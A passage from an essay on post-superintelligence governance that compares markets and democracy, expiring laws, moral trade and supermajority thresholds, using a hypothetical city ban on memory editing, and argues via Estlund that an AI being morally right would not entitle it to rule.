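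Goldstein and Salib expect AI to make bargaining very cheap, and they cite the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people who can bargain freely reach an efficient outcome whoever has the rights at the start. Suppose stopping the memory edits is worth $1 to each of the city's 900, and an edit is worth $5 to each of the 100. If the 100 have a right to edit, the 900 can buy them all out for any sum between $500 and $900. If the 900 have a right to forbid editing, the 100 would have to pay them $900 for permission that is worth only $500. Nobody edits a memory in either case, but each of the 100 receives at least $5 if they start with the right. So the city can't decide which right to start with on grounds of efficiency alone.

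A reader made a similar argument about markets in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of William MacAskill's essay *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A market without failures reaches a state where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but that state could be wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion. Getting from there to a good outcome may take an enormous transfer of wealth, in which case the good outcome would come mostly from the transfer rather than the market. Goldstein and Salib rely on voters to make such transfers, so much of what their system achieves depends on what majorities decide.

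They think democracy suits people who disagree about values. Elections give different groups some influence, legislatures work out compromises, and rights assure minorities that the majority won't override them. These features should matter more when the population includes enhanced humans, copies of human minds and many kinds of AI, because its members will probably disagree about more things and could do more damage by fighting.

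Democracy also corrects errors, even when voters don't know which policy is best, because they only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. The losers accept the result because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib expect error correction to become more valuable, since the far future is so uncertain and a dictator who lived for centuries could keep a bad policy going that long.

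This works well for failures that most voters feel. But if the city wrongly bans memory editing, the 900 notice no problem and have no reason to vote anyone out. Elections are worst at correcting mistakes that hurt only a minority, which are the mistakes people usually want rights to protect against.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone will permanently lock in a set of values. The standard account of lock-in assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic power, and they point out that none has ever existed. Regular elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make it harder for one to arise. They also think Kulveit and colleagues misapply the example of rentier states, which get their income from outside their own economies and need few citizens to collect it. If citizens own the AIs, the state has to tax those citizens, who could refuse to pay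 or shut down production, much as workers can strike today.

How rights and collective decision could be combined depends on who controls the police. Owners can shut down their machines only if the state can't seize them, and a state with robot soldiers probably could. An interview summarised in Forethought's *Liberalism Forever* discusses why AI could make autocracy more competitive, because a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers doesn't need a coalition of human supporters. This seems the biggest gap in the interview's case. Its main historical example is Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis and didn't foresee that democracies would build welfare states. But the workers who gained from those welfare states could strike, and their governments needed them as soldiers.

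Elections also stop correcting errors if someone can manufacture voters, so Goldstein and Salib would entrench some rules about AI voters. A city could deny the vote to AIs that obey a particular person, cap AIs' total share of the vote, limit how fast they reproduce, or require new AIs to vary randomly in ideology. They also suggest installing basic liberal values in new AIs. This seems risky even if the values are good, because voters designed to hold a value are unlikely to notice if it is mistaken.

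### Waiting until people know more

A society that doubts its present values might try to put off the most important decisions. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (January 2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society can seek wealth, knowledge, safety from catastrophe and better ways of deliberating before it knows what it will use them for.

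MacAskill also formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

Goldstein and Salib object to the threshold. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy. The coup would have a 20% chance of creating a society worth 50% of the maximum, and would otherwise create one worth nothing. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly create a society worth 45%. The coup's expected value is 0.2 × 50% = 10%, far below 45%, but only the coup could produce a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option MacAskill's view recommends.

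The example is a good reason not to maximise the *chance* of crossing a threshold, but MacAskill doesn't propose doing that. His definition also allows a moral objection to the coup. He counts a society's whole history as part of its outcome, so someone may hold that a future can't be near-best if a dictator seized power in it, even a benevolent one.

A broader complaint, which seems fair, is that such proposals sound liberal but become illiberal when somebody carries them out. MacAskill wants a viatopia to keep a wide variety of futures possible and to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. An AI that crushed every attempt at change would make a society very stable but leave it with hardly any options.

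Viatopia grew out of the long reflection, an older idea that MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord promoted. Forethought describes the long reflection as a stable state in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. In his earlier book, MacAskill thought this would be worth many centuries before locking in values or spreading to the stars. Goldstein and Salib reply that liberal societies change too fast. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes more than 350 times larger in 200 years. To finish reflecting before such a change, people would have to stop the growth, perhaps by banning AI development and the settlement of space.

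Both men had already written things that weaken this objection. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord expected people to go on pursuing knowledge and prosperity during the long reflection. MacAskill adds in a note to his essay that the reflection might take little calendar time, because so much AI would be available to think. A society could also ban only the irreversible steps. If nobody could claim another star for 200 years, people would still be free to trade, invent and grow rich. Schmidt, in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues that concern for long-term freedom can justify some restrictions on people alive now, for example to limit climate change. A ban on claiming stars that nobody can yet reach seems mild by comparison.

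AI would do most of the thinking in a quick reflection, and people might reject its conclusions. Goldstein and Salib imagine an AI that does millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour and reaches conclusions that hardly anyone accepts. A city could force people to obey these conclusions, which would be illiberal, or let the AI argue for them in public like anyone else, but it might persuade few people.

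### Rules that expire

A society that must decide before it knows enough to decide well can make its decisions temporary. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

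Intelsat, the multinational project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating definitive ones five years later and brought those into force after another four years. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks expiry dates are especially useful where nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as on the rights of AIs and the use of space.

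Who gains when a rule expires depends on what the rule protects. If a ban on memory editing expires, the 100 can have their edits, whereas the 900 can impose a ban once a charter protecting memory editing expires. The city could make restrictions expire and entrench protections, but residents would argue about which rules were restrictions, because the 900 would say that their ban protects a past that everyone shares.

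Madison replied to Jefferson in 1790 that regular expiry could leave the country without a government for a time and would make property less secure. He also thought that people who live under a law without repealing it have tacitly accepted it. AI could help prevent gaps by drafting replacements early. But it couldn't make people feel secure, since they would hesitate to make long-term plans that depend on a right ending in eighteen months.

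The right interval is also hard to choose. Jefferson used mortality tables to arrive at 19 years, roughly the time it would take for half the adults alive at the start to die. If people live for centuries, the same reasoning gives a much longer interval, but a rule made in ignorance needs a review as soon as people know more. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. But if the city's AIs think a thousand times faster than people, a law set to expire after 20 years of AI thinking would last about a week. The residents would have to vote every week or leave the renewals to the AIs.

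When a rule expires, that doesn't reverse what people did while it was in force. A two-year licence to launch probes has permanent effects once the probes have left. For space, MacAskill therefore also suggests delay. New treaties could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system, and other limits could begin once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's.

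### Bargains between people who will never agree

More time to reflect might increase moral disagreement, as MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They compare it to two people walking from the same spot, who are still close after ten metres whichever way they went, but may be very far apart after 100 miles. People agree about health and wealth partly because both help with almost any goal. Once they have plenty of both, they may find that their goals differ.

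MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in moral trade, where people with different values make exchanges that each side thinks improve the world. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in exchange for Annie not littering. On a larger scale, people with ordinary ideas of a good life could have the Milky Way, and utilitarians who want to maximize total happiness could have every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted, perhaps even if one was far smaller than the other. Groups can sometimes share the same resources too. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

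Such a bargain needs very little agreement about values, but it needs secure property and enforceable contracts. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a majority could ban things that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. The ban on memory editing fits this description quite well, since each of the 900 has one unit at stake and each of the 100 has five. If the 900 can impose the ban by voting for it, they have no reason to offer the 100 anything.

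Trade also helps some people much more than others. Two groups that each want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have little to offer each other, because no act of worship serves both. Either group could trade more easily with environmentalists. A bargain might also be easier before anyone becomes very wealthy, because people who would settle today for a few comforts may want ever more galaxies once they are rich. That would count against the proposals to delay decisions about space.

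The worst problem is threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, he has less left for what he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, he would probably prefer that Alice had never existed, whereas he would welcome a trade with her.

Even rare threats could ruin a good future if causing great harm takes few resources. Suppose people use 2% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit used this way does as much harm as 50 ordinary units do good. For every 100 units of resources, the threats then do 100 units of harm and the rest does 98 units of good, so the world is slightly worse than an empty one. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with the right values may be less willing to threaten others. They could then lose most of their resources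 to extortion, even if no one ever carried out a threat.

A law against threats is the obvious remedy, but MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. People who expect to gain from threats have a reason to oppose it. The law would also have to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. The 900's demand that the 100 give up memory editing or lose their jobs is extortion if the 100 are entitled to those jobs, but perhaps only hard bargaining if they aren't. So people have to settle some questions about rights before they can write the law.

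Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) suggests a way to make threats less harmful. A negotiating AI could deliberately start to care about something trivial, such as whether anyone destroys a certain worthless object, as much as it cares about suffering. An extortionist could then threaten the object instead, and carrying out the threat would do little harm. This works only if the extortionist has no independent reason to prefer the original target and believes that the AI really cares about the object.

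Bargains are also hard to correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible, which would help people who don't trust each other. But anyone who later regretted such a contract could escape it only if every other party agreed. Goldstein and Salib reply that contracts, elections and laws already allow commitments of many strengths and lengths, and see no clear reason why people would want the strongest.

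### How many people must agree?

A city can also protect its minorities by requiring more votes for some decisions than for others. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how large a majority someone would want if she didn't yet know which side of future votes she would be on. If few people have to agree, they may often overrule her, but if nearly everyone has to, she will spend a great deal of time and effort reaching decisions. Buchanan and Tullock argued that she should choose the rule that minimizes the combined burden of being overruled and reaching decisions.

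A simple formula illustrates this. Let *q* be the share of people who must agree, and let *c* measure how expensive it is to negotiate. Suppose her total cost is

100(1 − *q*)² + *cq*²

where the first term is the cost of being overruled and the second is the cost of deciding. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, so −200(1 − *q*) + 2*cq* = 0, which gives

*q* = 100 / (100 + *c*).

The best *q* is 0.5, or about half the votes, when *c* is 100, 0.8 when *c* is 25, and 0.99 when *c* is 1. AI that made negotiation much cheaper would therefore make near-unanimity the best rule. The city's ban has 900 votes out of 1,000, so it passes when *c* is 25 and fails when *c* is 1. Cheap negotiation would therefore protect the other 100 people, provided the city had no ban to begin with. But if people held out for a better price whenever the city needed their votes, they might push *c* back up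 to 25, and the ban would pass.

Buchanan and Tullock thought people would want larger majorities where they had more to lose. If being overruled about one's own mind is four times as harmful, 400 replaces 100 in the formula. With *c* at 25, the best *q* is 400/425, or about 0.94, and the ban fails even though negotiation is still fairly difficult. On this approach, a right works like a very high threshold for decisions that could hurt someone badly. It is weaker than a side constraint, because a majority of 95% could still override it.

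The formula leaves out the harm of being blocked. A resident may need the city to act, and a near-unanimity rule lets a few neighbours stop it. If this harm is 100*q*², her total cost becomes 100(1 − *q*)² + (100 + *c*)*q*². Even if negotiation is free, the best *q* is 0.5. The political scientist Douglas Rae argued along these lines in 1969 that someone who minds being blocked as much as being overruled, and who doesn't know which side she will be on, should choose majority rule.

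Easy negotiation is therefore a reason to require near-unanimity only where people can manage fairly well without a collective decision. That is plausible for memory editing, because residents who can't agree on a rule can each do as they like with their own memories, but much less plausible for an epidemic.

The method also works best before people know their interests. Goldstein and Salib, citing Buchanan and Tullock, argue that everyone should prefer rules against manufacturing voters if competing to make them would be costly, the winner uncertain and the result destructive. But once one resident owns most of the city's computers, she can be fairly sure of winning. The 900 and the 100 already know which side they are on, so they have probably missed the best time to choose a threshold for memory editing.

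The four arrangements differ as follows:

| Arrangement | What the city entrenches | Who decides the rest | How people correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Markets and elections** | Elections, separate powers, some rights and limits on AI voters | Buyers, sellers and majorities | They vote governments out and stop buying from bad firms |
| **Expiring rules** | The expiry dates | Whoever holds power until then | They let a rule lapse or renew it |
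| **Bargained compromise** | Property, contracts and, if possible, a ban on threats | The parties to each bargain | They renegotiate, with every party's consent |
| **Voting thresholds** | The share of votes that each kind of decision needs | Any majority that is large enough | They repeal a rule if enough of them agree |

A city could use all four together. It might require 94% of the vote for any rule about people's own minds, make every such rule expire after two years, and let the 900 pay the 100 not to edit their memories in the meantime. But the residents would still have to agree on what each person is entitled to at the start. Those entitlements determine who has to pay whom, whether a demand is a threat, and whether a high threshold protects the 100 or an existing ban.

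### Letting AI settle moral philosophy first

Perhaps AI could work out what people are entitled to before they negotiate, which is roughly what one co-author of *AI 2040* recommends. AIs may not become good at philosophy by default, so the hope behind the plan is that people will spend many years working with AIs of roughly human ability and make progress on that problem.

There may be no moral truths for the AIs to discover. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if such truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, the correct view will probably seem alien to most people, who may refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there are none, AIs advising different people could reason flawlessly and still reach different conclusions. Even two utilitarians would reach the same conclusion only if they agreed on exactly which experiences are best.

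Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful about people who avoid moral truths. They argue that someone who isolates himself to protect his beliefs may die without passing them on, but if he seeks converts, he risks being converted himself. They admit that this favours progress only if open argument tends to spread true ideas rather than catchy ones. In the experiments with champion debaters, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

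Suppose an AI does find the right answers. The American philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that this wouldn't entitle it to rule. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more than others about which these are. He denies that knowing more gives anyone authority, and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" His argument runs roughly as follows:

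1. Nobody has legitimate power over others unless its justification is acceptable to every reasonable point of view.
2. Reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are.
3. So no one can justify ruling others simply by being a moral expert, even if she really is one.

The first premise is the most controversial, because somebody has to decide which points of view are reasonable. A defender of the AI might say that anyone who rejects a superintelligence's proof is unreasonable. But most residents couldn't follow the proof, and it seems reasonable for them to hesitate before giving power to a system whose reasoning they can't check.

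Estlund thinks authority can exist without actual consent. In his example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash, and the passenger says he doesn't accept her authority. Estlund thinks the passenger must obey anyway, because refusing consent would be wrong. An AI that could stop an epidemic might have this kind of authority for as long as the emergency lasted. But memory editing isn't a comparable emergency, and a resident who hears the AI's arguments and remains unconvinced hasn't obviously done anything wrong.

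Goldstein and Salib would rather give AIs with their own values a vote than defer to them entirely. An AI could then try to persuade the other voters, who could refuse. Estlund's argument also protects both sides in the city. The AI isn't entitled to stop the 100 just because it is right that memory editing is wrong, or to overrule the 900 just because it is right that the ban is unjust. For the AI to overrule the 900, the 100 would have to show that they have a right it may enforce.
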